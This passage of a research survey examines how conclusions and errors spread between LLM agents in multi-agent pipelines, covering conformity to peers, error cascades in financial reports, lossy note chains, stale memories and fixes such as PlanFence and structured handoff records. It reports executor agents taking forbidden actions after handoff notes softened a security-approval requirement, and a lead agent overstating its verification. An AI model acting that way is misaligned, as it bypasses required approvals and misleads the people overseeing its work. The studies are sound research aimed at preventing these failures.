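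Reasoning was unreliable in the handoff study, perhaps because the wrong answers there were senders' real mistakes, while the peers' wrong answers in these conformity tests were usually arbitrary. When Gong and colleagues planted wrong conclusions themselves, reasoning cut DeepSeek-V3.2's override rate on HotpotQA from 45% to 9% and Kimi K2.6's from 15% to 1%. Senders' real mistakes may be more convincing than planted ones, or may occur on harder questions. A defense that works against planted errors may therefore fail in ordinary use.

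### Source labels

The two lines of research disagree more about whether the source matters. Soffer and colleagues showed 12 open models a unanimous wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the peers had no label, 16.7% when they were from the model's own group and 7.6% when they were from another. Even when the groups were meaningless, models assigned to "Group Blue" followed blue peers 16.4% of the time and green peers 4.2%. Since color had no bearing on who was right, the models must have given at least one group the wrong weight.

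Credentials also made models more likely to follow a peer. Models followed peers 19.6% of the time when the peers were described as safety-aligned and 6.2% when they were described as lacking that status. Cho and colleagues found that a peer with expertise in the subject changed 55% of answers, compared with 48% for a peer from another field. Rank and education made smaller differences. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found in *Belief in Authority* that expert roles swayed discussions between agents more than formal rank did, but only when the expert took a clear position.

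Qu and colleagues also report that models follow authority figures more when there are more of them. But each added authority figure in that test also added a vote for the same answer, so the number of votes may explain much of the increase. In a cleaner comparison, they gave one of six peers in a divided group a job title such as "team leader", which raised the harmful revision rate from 16% to 21%.

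These results are compatible with the handoff study finding no label effect. With 64 to 70 questions per model, that study could have missed an effect of a few points. Its labels, such as "teammate", also gave little information about reliability. And its messages contained full reasoning, whereas a model given a bare answer has little besides the label to judge it by. Soffer and colleagues' results support this last explanation, because most of the label effects disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. Claude Sonnet 5, which adopted far more suggestions from a source described as trustworthy, was also responding to a claim without supporting evidence.

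A label that reflects a real track record should influence a model, but the credentials in these experiments were only words in a prompt, which an attacker or a careless developer could also write. Soffer and colleagues therefore recommend that systems authenticate agents' identities externally and collect each agent's answer before it sees the others'.

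## What happens to a conclusion as it passes through several agents?

When an agent adopts its predecessor's wrong answer, the answer is still recognizable. But in a longer chain, each agent also rewrites what it receives, so a number may become a percentage, and a firm rule may become a passing remark. Later agents may then be unable to find the original claim or check it.

### One false figure in a financial report

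In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) studied four agents that worked in sequence to produce financial reports. A researcher agent extracted figures from a company's official filings, an analyst calculated growth rates and ratios from those figures, and a writer turned the results into 300 to 500 words of prose. A reviewer then checked the prose for internal consistency, without any source documents.

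The paper uses Boeing's cost of goods sold as an example of the problem. The true figure is $63.1 billion, but the researcher agent reports $71.2 billion. The analyst then calculates that costs rose by 8.3%, the writer attributes the rise to "supply chain disruptions", and the reviewer approves the report. An 8.3% rise to $71.2 billion implies a cost of $65.7 billion the year before. If that earlier figure was right, the true cost fell by 4%, and the report explains an increase that didn't happen. The reviewer can't notice this because the false numbers are consistent with one another.

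To measure the effect, Singh and Pawar planted 346 errors in the researcher's answers to 140 questions. They changed dollar amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. GPT-4o then looked for suspicious claims in each agent's output without knowing the right answers, and a simple program compared the numbers with the right answers.

| Output examined | Errors flagged by GPT-4o | Errors flagged by the program |
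|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72% | 92% |
| Analyst | 60% | 73% |
| Writer | 53% | 65% |
| Reviewer | 51% | 67% |

In the final reports, 82 of the errors (24%) escaped both. Singh and Pawar conclude that rewriting makes errors harder to detect. That is plausible for errors like the Boeing growth rate, which a reader could check only by redoing the calculation. But a short report also leaves out many of the researcher's figures, so some of the errors that escaped may no longer have been in the reports.

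In a second experiment, where the agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 39% of the planted figures disappeared from the final report without any checks. The paper doesn't give this number for the first experiment. If it was similar, GPT-4o flagged more than 80% of the false figures that remained, a higher share than at the start. But a figure that disappears can still leave a false growth rate behind.

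### Checks between agents

The second experiment compared three versions of the pipeline. Without checks, 60.7% of the planted errors survived into the final report, and with one check at the end, 58.4% did. With a check after every handoff, 16.2% survived, and 96 of 140 reports contained no planted errors, compared with 28 when the only check was at the end. The checking program had the benchmark's reference answers. A real system would not have these, but it could compare extracted figures with the filings.

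The final check could flag errors but not correct them, so it could not have reduced how many survived. The checks between agents showed the next agent which figures were wrong. The experiment therefore shows that early correction works but leaves open whether late correction does. A fairer test would let the final check send the report back for correction.

Singh and Pawar also offer a formula for survival. They call the share of errors that a check misses its escape probability, and they measured 24.6% for the first check, 48.3% for the second and 89.3% for the third. Multiplying these gives the predicted share of errors that survive all three:

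0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

The measured survival rate was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to the program sometimes failing to match numbers written in different formats, such as "$71.2 billion" and "71.2B".

A bigger problem is that multiplication is valid only if the checks miss errors independently. The first check caught 75.4% of the errors, and the second and third raised the total to only 76.9%. The 23.1% that all three missed was more than twice the predicted share. A smaller share survived into the reports, presumably because some of the false figures dropped out anyway.

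The 89.3% figure also makes late errors look harder to catch than they were. By the third check, only about a quarter of the original 346 planted figures were still in the text. It flagged 10.7% of the original 346, which is more than 40% of those that remained.

Catching an error did not always repair the report. In 87 of 266 interventions, the next agent dropped the wrong number without inserting the right one. Reports from the fully checked pipeline scored 3.93 out of 5 for internal consistency, compared with 4.44 with the final check and 4.16 with no checks. But the final check changed nothing, so the difference between 4.44 and 4.16 must be noise, and the apparent drop in consistency from full checking is not much larger. The best time to check a figure is still right after extraction, when a program can compare it directly with the filing.

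### What a chain of notes loses

A chain can also lose knowledge even when nobody plants an error. Liu tested this with 56 small text-based worlds whose rules the agents had to discover. In one, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials, but the agent isn't told this or what the goal is. Each attempt, or "life", is scored from 0 to 5 and ends when the agent runs out of moves, breaks a fatal rule or reaches the goal.

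In the main test, eight agents played one life each. Each agent received only a note of up to 300 characters from its predecessor, then wrote one for its successor, which would face the same rules in a different layout. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores over the last four lives of each eight-life sequence.

| What the agent had to work from | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.96 |
| A note from the previous agent in the chain | 3.77 |
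| Its own complete history of earlier lives | 4.41 |
| The designer's 300-character statement of the rules | 4.96 |

Agents with an inherited note scored almost twice as high as agents that received nothing, so they would have done much worse by ignoring the notes. But a single agent gained 2.45 points from its own experience, and the chain missed 0.64 of those points, or 26%. Across six models, the shortfall ranged from 19% to 48%. A chain of eight agents did about as well as a single agent had after two and a half to four lives.

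Liu then looked for the cause in the ten worlds where GPT-6.1 Sol lost most. The ordinary chain scored 1.65. When each writer could also read the full record of all earlier lives, the score rose to 3.47 with notes of the same length. When agents received that record instead of a note, they scored 4.29, close to the 4.24 of a single agent that had played every life. Most of the loss therefore came from writing each note from the previous one. Across all 56 worlds, giving writers the record still recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost.

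Liu's explanation is that notes carry conclusions, but a rule that takes several lives to work out is at first only a set of puzzling observations. An agent that sees a lamp blink may not know that this matters and may leave it out of its note, so the next agent can't compare it with its own observations. A rule is short and obviously useful once somebody has worked it out. When a note stated a fact correctly, the next note also did so 89% of the time. A fact missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% of the time. False statements were fairly rare, but the next note repeated 60% of them and corrected 16%.

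The notes contained observations, and in the hardest worlds about 65% of their content described events in a single game. But they had too few observations from different lives to reveal a rule. This would explain why a limit of 1,500 characters raised the score from 1.65 to 3.83, while asking writers to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open did not help.

Software that repeatedly compacts an agent's context has the same weakness if it writes each summary from the last one. Liu recommends storing the full record outside the context and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. The worlds are artificial, so the size of the loss may differ in real work.

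### When a requirement becomes a caveat

Rewriting made the false Boeing figure look better supported, but it can also weaken a sound conclusion. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer agent finds that a summary can't go to an outside vendor until the security team approves it. The handoff note describes the approval as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The executor agent then acknowledges that approval is missing but tries to send the summary anyway.

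The researchers describe such a restriction using four items: the instruction to stop, the unmet condition, who can resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. A note is complete if it contains all four, and it preserves the restriction if the action still depends on meeting the condition. A complete note can still fail to preserve the restriction, for example by presenting the condition as optional.

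In all 1,296 main runs, the reviewer had correctly identified the restriction. When the note passed the restriction on directly, the restriction always survived and the executor never took a forbidden action. When the note left the approval for the next agent to resolve, 77% of the restrictions lost their force and 61% of the executors chose a forbidden action. Repeated summarizing weakened more restrictions (97%) but led to fewer forbidden actions (32%), so an acceptable final action doesn't prove that the note preserved the restriction.

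These rates don't show how often agents soften restrictions unprompted, because the researchers chose the framing of each note. They also had executors treat the note as authoritative and its caveats as non-binding, which made forbidden actions more likely.

The researchers next ran each of 64 mostly damaged notes twice under several conditions. Before any repair, 5% of the notes preserved the restriction and 11% were complete.

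| Change | Executor recognized the restriction | Executor chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 85% |
| All four items added to the note | 99% | 0% |
| All items except the instruction to stop | 41% | 7% |
| Note unchanged, executor told to check authorization | 77% | 2% |

Telling the executor to check authorization prevented almost as many forbidden actions as repairing the note did. But it left the note damaged, so any later agent without the same instruction would face the same problem. If several agents will read a note, repairing it is better.

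### Where errors start

The researchers introduced all the financial errors at the first agent. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) instead examines agents' own mistakes on multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor solved the question with that answer in view, and a critic gave the final answer. On AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, the planner's answer was wrong 40% of the time with GPT-4o, 13% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 7% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

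Barrak concludes that the planner's error rate is the strongest predictor of failure. But the method of assigning blame favors this conclusion, because the planner gets the blame whenever all three agents are wrong, even if the question was too hard for any of them.

Barrak's results also show that later agents can make up for a poor start. On AGIEval, the final answer was right 91% of the time with GPT-4o as planner, Claude as executor and Gemini as critic, and 92% of the time with the order reversed. With GPT-4o in all three roles, it was right only 77% of the time. Having a strong model somewhere in the chain mattered more than having it first.

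Claude was the best executor. It corrected a wrong answer in 10% of cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 0.25%. These seem to be shares of all cases, so they understate how often Claude fixed a mistake when there was one. They also compare two different agents' answers, so they are not rates of rescue and override.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that human experts often disagreed about which step caused a failure, as did repeated runs of GPT-5.1. A failure may not have a single origin when one agent makes a mistake and another misses a chance to correct it.

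### Predicting how far an error will spread

A developer may want to know how vulnerable a system is before it fails. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) takes a simple approach, comparing each agent's error score with that of the agent before it. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that also works when the chain branches or loops.

They run the same question with and without a planted error. Another model then scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs, from 0 to 1. From many such pairs, the researchers estimate how strongly each agent responds:

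change in output = M × change in input

M is a grid of numbers because the method tracks four kinds of error, and one kind can lead to another. With only one kind, M would be a single number. If the first agent passes on 0.8 of a change and the second passes on 0.5, a change of 0.6 in the first agent's input becomes 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24 in the final output. If a change reaches an agent by several routes, the method combines them using a second set of estimated weights.

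The method was good at ranking set-ups by how strongly they responded to errors. Its rank correlation with the measured responses averaged 0.84 (1 would be a perfect ranking), compared with 0.47 for a model that predicted the final change directly from the first. It was hardly better at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. A developer can therefore use it to help choose between designs, but not to predict reliably how much damage to expect.

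The method can also suggest where to intervene. When the researchers disabled one agent's function, accuracy fell from 32% to about 17%. Restoring the original instructions of the single agent the method identified brought accuracy back to about 31%.

Errors lowered accuracy much more when they entered through input that all the agents shared, since agents that have all read the same false statement can't correct one another. A false statement in the shared input lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. The same kind of error in one agent's input lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points.

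Ganguly and colleagues' formula estimates the risk that an individual answer is wrong. In sequential systems, they found that tracking this risk through the whole chain raised AUROC modestly, by about 0.03.

### When a reported error counts as an error

Measurements of how false claims spread between agents can go wrong if they don't distinguish making a false claim from reporting one. A June 2026 study concluded that showing every agent its teammates' outputs raised the rate of false statements by 34%, and called this contamination. Rodrigues (2026) withdrew that claim in a new version, *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*.

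Three agents were planning a trip, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong city. A planner that found the error might write that the booking record lists Lisbon but the task says Barcelona. But the scoring model had instructions to flag any statement that contradicted the facts, so it could count that sentence as the planner's own mistake.

The original outputs no longer exist, so Rodrigues had three models re-score 1,832 outputs from a later version of the experiment. For each fact, they recorded whether the agent asserted a wrong value itself or attributed it to another source. The increase in wrong values when agents saw one another's outputs then splits into two parts:

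change in mentions (+0.20) = change in assertions (−0.02) + change in attributed values (+0.22)

The small fall in assertions was not statistically significant. Of 50 outputs from the booking agent's teammates, 49 attributed the wrong city to another source and none asserted it. A developer who relied on the original scores might have chosen a system whose agents hide their disagreements.

People have not yet checked the new labels, and the agents were instructed to point out discrepancies. Further tests in November gave mixed results. Sharing outputs lowered the rate of asserted errors by 0.05 when two judges had to agree, but raised it by 0.016 when either judge was enough. When the agents were Claude Opus 5.5, the rate fell from about 16% to 2% in a test with 16 trials per condition, so sharing outputs can help strong agents correct an error instead of spreading it.

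The financial pipeline may have a similar measurement problem. The first check flagged 75% of the planted figures, but 70% still appeared in the analyst's output. The analyst may have mentioned some of them only to report that they were wrong.

### How these failures fit a general taxonomy

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known classification of such failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They derived its 14 types of failure from 150 records of agents at work and applied them to 1,642 records from seven software frameworks. Problems in system design made up 44.2% of the failures, problems between agents 32.3%, and poor verification 23.5%.

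These are shares of all failures, so they don't show how often a system fails. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) instead counted the conversations in which each category appeared, using three small models. Design problems appeared in 88% of conversations, coordination problems in 68% and verification problems in 59%. Training the models to collaborate lowered the rates of coordination and verification problems by 5 to 6 points but didn't change the rate of design problems.

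A failure involving an inherited conclusion can fit more than one category. The reviewer who approved the Boeing report failed to verify it, but the system's designers had given them nothing to verify it with. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classifies a similar case as inadequate checking. In that case, later agents in a forecasting pipeline settled on a confident probability without checking whether earlier agents had found any substantial evidence.

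Liu's chains fit MAST less well. MAST includes cases where an agent withholds information, but the note writers in Liu's chains often had not yet understood the rule. Someone reading the conversation afterwards might find no point where anyone failed.

A later taxonomy is more relevant to softened restrictions. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organizations and had separate files and tools. Their 20 types of failure include changing a task's limits while delegating it, for example by dropping a price ceiling, and producing a final record that nobody can trace back to the instructions behind it.

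The agents in those runs used recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. None of them went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, although agents occasionally repeated calculations. This may be partly because only one agent could search the web in some scenarios. In one case, a lead agent reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" after reading the outlets' text only in another agent's quotations.

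## How can an agent tell whether a recorded conclusion still holds?

A recorded conclusion may have been wrong from the start, or it may have been right when it was written and gone out of date. In the invented case, Monday's diagnosis of pneumonia was wrong if the patient had heart failure all along. If she did have pneumonia and the antibiotics have cured it, the diagnosis was right but no longer describes her.

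These two faults need different checks. Rereading Monday's X-ray could show that the diagnosis was wrong from the start, but it would confirm an outdated diagnosis, because the X-ray will still show pneumonia after the patient recovers. To discover that a conclusion is outdated, an agent needs newer evidence and a reason to look for it.

A recorded conclusion often stops being true without anyone saying so. If a user mentions unpacking boxes in San Francisco, an agent should stop suggesting restaurants near the user's old address in Sydney. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a later remark undermines an earlier memory without openly contradicting it. The best model tested scored 55.2%. Models often retrieved the new information but failed to act on it.

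### Which memories agents choose to check

An agent with many inherited conclusions can't check them all. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, August 2026) tested how agents use a limited number of checks. The agent worked on growth for a fictional software company and inherited six one-line memories from earlier sessions. Each memory had an archived source record, and the agent could open two of them.

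One memory was a recommendation not to repeat a discount that had brought in 31% more new accounts but lowered renewals by 12 points. In some episodes, a follow-up record from day 68 reversed this recommendation. According to the follow-up, the drop in renewals came from an error in the analysis, and discounts were approved as a response to price competition. Nobody had updated the memory, but an agent that opened the source record would also see the follow-up. On day 76 the agents chose what to check, and on day 79 they had to respond to a competitor's second price cut.

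Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI checked the discount memory in 20% of episodes, less often than the 33% expected from picking two memories at random. When Nakayashiki replaced the bad result and the warning with neutral text, the rate rose to 67%. Earlier work with the same scenario found that agents mostly check the memories that support the plan they already favor.

Under a second policy, the experimenter reassigned one of the agent's two checks to the outdated memory. The table shows how often the final decision matched the current record.

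| Test | Agent chose both checks | One check reassigned |
|---|---|---|
| Discount, six models | 23% | 97% |
| Choice of supplier, six models | 24% | 97% |
| Discount, ten other models | 37% | 99% |

The agents readily used the follow-up once they saw it. In the main run, all 32 agents that chose to open the discount record followed the new advice, compared with 2 of the 118 that did not open it. When the source record agreed with the memory, reassigning a check made almost no difference. The improvement was smaller, from 25% to 87%, in an earlier version of the supplier test that contained a contradictory deadline.

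The warning about the discount was wrong from the start because it rested on a faulty analysis. The warning about the supplier was right at first but went out of date. The supplier once made only 61% of its deliveries on time, but that figure reached 96% and 97% in its two latest quarters. Agents missed both kinds of fault about equally often, which makes sense, since a one-line memory looks the same in either case.

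The agents' choices may have been reasonable. None of them was planning to offer a discount when it chose its checks, and the experiment doesn't show how often such warnings become outdated in practice. But outdated warnings are harder to discover by experience than bad recommendations. An agent that follows a bad recommendation sees the bad result, while one that obeys an outdated warning doesn't try the action, so it never learns that the action would have worked.

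Checking a memory is most valuable when it has probably changed and the change would alter the decision. Nakayashiki tried a cue for each condition. Showing the date of the newest source record beside each memory did not measurably help. Three of the six memories had newer records, and the dates didn't show which change mattered. A one-sentence instruction to prefer memories that restrict one of the available actions worked far better. In a version with three such memories, one of them outdated, the instruction raised the share of decisions that agreed with the current record from 11% to 100%.

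The test favored this instruction because the outdated warning concerned the most tempting action. With two checks and three warnings, choosing among the warnings at random would have found the outdated one two times in three. With one check, the instruction led agents to it in 44% of episodes, not far above the 33% expected by chance. Agents also did better with more checks, finding the outdated warning 89% of the time without any instruction when they could open four of the six original records.

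### New facts and old plans

An agent can also know the latest facts and still act on an outdated plan. In an example from *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026), a planner writes a shipping plan from version 3 of an order's requirements. A cancellation then creates version 4, but nobody replaces the plan. Another agent loads the latest plan and the latest requirements, follows the plan, and ships the canceled order. A check for outdated files would find nothing wrong, because no newer plan exists.

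Three version numbers matter for each input to a plan:

- the version that the planner used (3 in this example);
- the version that the acting agent now holds (4);
- the current version, according to the system responsible for it (4).

An ordinary freshness check compares only the last two, which match. The researchers' system, PlanFence, compares all three:

1. When a planner stores a plan, the software attaches the identifiers of the records it gave the planner.
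2. Before an important action, such as shipping, PlanFence follows those identifiers back to the inputs. If the planner worked from a review of the requirements, PlanFence goes from the plan to the review and from the review to the requirements.
3. It asks the system responsible for each input for the current version.
4. If all three versions match, the action goes ahead. If they don't, PlanFence fetches any missing update and requests a new plan, which must pass the same check. It blocks the action after a second mismatch, or if a link is missing.

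The model never has to remember which inputs it used.

To test how much the links contribute, Chen and colleagues used S-Bus, an existing checker that logs what an agent reads during a session and, before the agent acts, checks whether those records have changed. When one session both made the plan and carried it out, S-Bus detected all 30 changes. After a handoff it missed all 30, because the new session had read only the new requirements and the old ones were not in its log. When the researchers gave S-Bus the record versions that the inherited plan was based on, it again detected all 30. PlanFence detected 29, and the remaining trial timed out during startup.

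PlanFence also corrected the plan in all 30 runs of a live test with five agents, while a system that only refreshed the facts acted on the old plan every time. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the simpler system refreshed the facts after the agent had chosen its action. When the agent received the new facts before choosing, it adapted its action in 28 of 30 runs, but none of the 30 tasks succeeded because a later agent still had the old facts and undid the correct action.

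Matching versions don't guarantee a good plan. In a control test where no input changed, 2 of 30 decisions were wrong. A trivial edit to the requirements, meanwhile, would trigger unnecessary replanning. PlanFence also can't detect changes to inputs that the application failed to record. It can stop work altogether when inputs change too fast. With two relevant changes a second and a two-second delay for replanning, it blocked all 30 trials.

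Another approach flags everything that depends on a fact as soon as the fact changes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, do this with links between memories. Suppose an agent has noted that a hotel has a free room, concluded that it is the best option, and decided to book it. If the hotel then sells out, the software labels the note as superseded, the conclusion as needing verification, and the decision as history. A similar note about another hotel stays active because it isn't linked to the first note. The idea goes back to the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s, programs that withdrew a belief when its justification failed.

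There is still little evidence that this improves answers. Wang and colleagues built 100 cases with 300 questions and supplied the links between memories themselves. When they removed the step that flags dependent memories, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11, but the increase was not statistically significant. Finding the links in ordinary notes may be the harder problem, and they leave it to future work.

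### What a record needs to contain

All these checks depend on what someone wrote down earlier. *Generated Context versus Governed State* (Pissarra and Souza, 2026) proposes a patient record that keeps evidence separate from the system's current conclusions. Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* describes a simpler record that the company already uses. When its AI agents investigate security alerts, a lead agent called the Director keeps a journal that all the others read.

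| Item | Proposed patient record | Slack's journal |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Where each entry came from, and whether it is an observation, a report, an inference or a prediction | The Director writes every entry and labels its type, such as "finding" or "hypothesis" |
| Date | When the event happened, when someone documented it, when the system received it, and when the system took it into account | Time, phase and round of the investigation |
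| Evidence | Links from each conclusion to the evidence behind it | Optional citations to evidence |
| Version | Corrections are new entries linked to the old ones, which remain readable | Entries accumulate in order |
| Open questions | Unresolved conflicts and missing measurements | Entries of the type "question" |
| Rejected paths | Contradicted, superseded and retracted claims stay visible | "Decision" entries can name an option the Director chose not to pursue |

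The four dates help a reader tell a careless conclusion from one that later evidence overturned. A discharge summary that arrives in February may describe a blood test from January. A reader who sees only the test date could wrongly blame a doctor for ignoring the result in January.

Pissarra and Souza illustrate the proposal with a patient who needs a scan with contrast dye, which can be risky for people with poor kidney function. The last kidney test in the record is from January 2022 and looks normal enough. Another hospital tested the patient in 2023, but the results never reached this record. An agent that searches the record in 2024 may find the 2022 value and approve the scan. Under the proposal, the record would instead list the patient's current kidney function as unknown, give the last known value with its date, and suggest a quick blood test.

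The proposal treats missing information with the same care. "No known allergies" could mean that nobody asked, that the patient reported none, that a test was negative, or that the allergy list is in another hospital's system. Each meaning calls for a different response. When a diagnosis expires, the record would keep it and label it as superseded, so staff could see how long it had remained in copied notes. Pissarra and Souza work for a company that builds such systems, and report no experiment testing whether the design improves care.

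Slack relies on its records instead of passing message history from one agent run to the next. Besides the journal, agents receive a timeline of events and a scored list of findings. A separate agent, the Critic, produces both. It can open the tool calls that a finding cites to see what the earlier agent saw. Of 170,000 findings, the Critic rated 26% below "plausible", including 15% that had no evidence or misinterpreted it. The Critic is itself a language model, and the article doesn't report how often its ratings are right.

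A shared journal can also spread a conclusion too early. In Slack's sample investigation, the Director recorded a preliminary assessment that the alert was a false alarm, and five minutes later noted that all four expert agents agreed. If the experts had already read that assessment, their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent opinions. But the Director also wrote down what it still had to verify, which gave the experts something specific to look for.

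### Asking a question at the handoff

When a record leaves something out, the receiving agent can ask the sender. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a small model called AgentAsk that reads each message between agents and decides whether to ask a question, which agent to ask, and what to ask. They first sorted the errors in 824 agent logs. Wrong or damaged information made up 37% of the errors, missing details 29%, and unclear references 27%. In the other 7%, the task had gone to an agent that lacked the skill for it.

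AgentAsk learned to ask questions by imitating a stronger model. Further training rewarded it for useful questions and penalized it for asking often. Adding it to four existing multi-agent systems raised average scores on five benchmarks by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points. Using GPT-5 in the same role raised them by 4.4 to 4.7 points but cost more. In one system, on school arithmetic, AgentAsk increased running time by 8% and cost by 5%, while GPT-5 increased them by 29% and 34%.

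A single question resolved 83% of the cases with missing details, but only 58% of those with unclear references and 50% of those where the agent lacked the skill. These figures may be too high, because Lin and colleagues counted a problem as resolved if no further question was needed, even if nobody had confirmed the answer. Asking may also fail in ways these benchmarks don't test. A sender that believes a wrong figure may repeat it, and whoever wrote an old note may no longer be available.

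### The cost of rediscovery

An agent that distrusts everything it inherits has to rediscover what its predecessor knew. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured this repeated work for coding agents. They had an agent running Qwen3.6-27B start fixing 75 real software bugs and interrupted it at up to three points on each bug: after its first change to the code, after its first test result, and after its first change following a failed test. This produced 181 half-finished tasks.

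A second agent then took over each task. It always had the code as the first agent had left it. In some runs it also received the full log of the first agent's actions, a prose summary, or a structured note with fixed fields for changed files, test results, remaining doubts and the next step. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the median number of steps, counting both the model's actions and the tools' responses.

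| What the second agent received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 46%, 99 steps | 43%, 49 steps | 34%, 175 steps |
| Code and full log | 53%, 41 steps | 49%, 21 steps | 49%, 73 steps |
| Code and prose summary | 51%, 53 steps | 44%, 33 steps | 44%, 123 steps |
| Code and structured note | 51%, 55 steps | 44%, 39 steps | 45%, 125 steps |

Giving the models an account of the earlier work cut the number of steps by 20% to 59% and the total amount of text they read by 42% to 63%, even though the full log made the first prompt about twelve times as long. These savings don't account for what it took to write the notes. The gains in solved tasks were smaller, and for the two kinds of note they were statistically significant only with Devstral.

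Much of Devstral's gain from the summary came from leaving finished work alone. In 61 of the 181 tasks, the first agent had already fixed the bug when the researchers interrupted it. Devstral kept 47 of these fixes intact with only the code and 60 with a summary. The difference accounts for 13 of the 17 extra tasks it solved with a summary. On the 110 tasks that still needed a fix and had no new damage, the summary raised the number solved only from 15 to 18.

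All of these agents inherited the code, so none started completely fresh. Their instructions were to treat the notes as history and verify important claims, so the savings come from using the notes with some caution. The study doesn't show what would happen if agents trusted the notes without checking them.

Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, tested six models on 1,039 unfinished tasks. In 300 of them, the model had to find the code relevant to a bug, given either the latest messages or a structured record of the same length. When the earlier work had touched the relevant files, the structured record preserved 93% of their locations, compared with 13% for the latest messages. All six models found the relevant code more accurately with the structured record.

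The other 739 tasks tested whether a model could continue a conversation, an order or a report while keeping track of what had changed. GPT-5.4 worked from five kinds of context.

| What GPT-5.4 received | Requirements met, on average | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|---|
| Prose summary | 87% | 43% |
| Latest messages | 90% | 45% |
| Structured record | 93% | 52% |
| Full history | 95% | 58% |
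| The correct current state | 98% | 85% |

The last row includes information the model was supposed to work out itself. But the gap between the last two rows also shows how hard that is. Even with the earlier messages and actions in the full history, GPT-5.4 often failed to work out what was currently true and what remained to be done.

The advantage of structured records is less certain than the table suggests. When Li and colleagues also required the order status to match, five of the six models completed fewer tasks with a structured record than with the latest messages, although only one of these differences was statistically clear. Even under the original scoring, Kimi K2's average score fell from 83% to 79% with a structured record. Agents can also act wrongly when the record is correct. In one task, two models changed a delivery address again although the record showed that an earlier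 agent had already changed it. Such repetition was rare (2 cases in 114).

### When fuller notes mislead

Fuller notes help most when they contain evidence that the next agent can't easily recover, such as the result of a failed test. In one of KC and Budathoki's tasks, only the agent with the full log succeeded. In another, only the structured note worked, because it named the relevant test and recorded the first agent's doubts about its own partial fix. In a third, the structured note left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the agent using it failed while agents with the log or a summary succeeded. KC and Budathoki also saw agents follow a predecessor's mistaken interpretation instead of rechecking the code, and agents with full logs lose time on approaches that had already failed.

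An outdated fact can mislead a model even when its replacement is also in the context. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models numbered statements and told them that a higher number replaces a lower one on the same subject. One statement named Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a higher-numbered, invented one named Thomas Kyd, so the correct answer was Kyd.

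Researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B 74 questions, each with four statements. Both models answered every question correctly when the statements were the newest fact and three unrelated ones. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated fact, accuracy fell to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and 88% for Qwen3-14B, and the models gave the outdated answer in all 50 errors. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32% as the number of statements grew from about 4 to 34, although the newest fact was always among them.

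The outdated facts in this test were often true in the real world and the new ones false, so the models may have chosen the outdated facts because they matched their training data rather than because they were older. Larger models may also handle changed facts better. All six models that Li and colleagues tested did better on average with the full history than with a structured record, even though some facts changed along the way.

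Poikarayil and colleagues recommend that memory systems label replaced facts as inactive or give them less weight, while keeping a record of where they came from. Deleting the facts would also prevent this kind of error, but an agent could then no longer answer questions about the past or explain why an earlier decision once made sense.

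## Can a reviewer give an independent second judgment?

Good records let a reviewer trace a conclusion back to its evidence, but reading the conclusion first can influence the review. A second judgment that agrees with the first means little unless it could easily have come out differently. Hiding the first judgment helps, but two reviewers who never see each other's work can still make the same mistake.

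### Blind review by people

*Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations* describes the standard method for comparing fingerprints. An examiner first sees only the print from the crime scene, marks its features and records whether it is clear enough to use. The examiner sees a known person's print only after this, and then compares the two. In the experiment behind *Data on the interexaminer variation of minutia markup on latent fingerprints*, examiners could change their markings after seeing the second print, but the researchers kept a record of every change.

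This order doesn't protect examiners from other details of the case. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* cites an early experiment in which researchers gave fingerprint examiners prints they had judged before and led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* points out that examiners sometimes change their decisions even when nothing biases them, so some of those changes may have had nothing to do with the confession or alibi.

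Some crime laboratories now hide such details from their examiners. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* reports a persistent objection to this, which is that context makes decisions more accurate. A confession is evidence of guilt, but the court will hear about it too, and if it has already influenced the fingerprint result, the court counts it twice.

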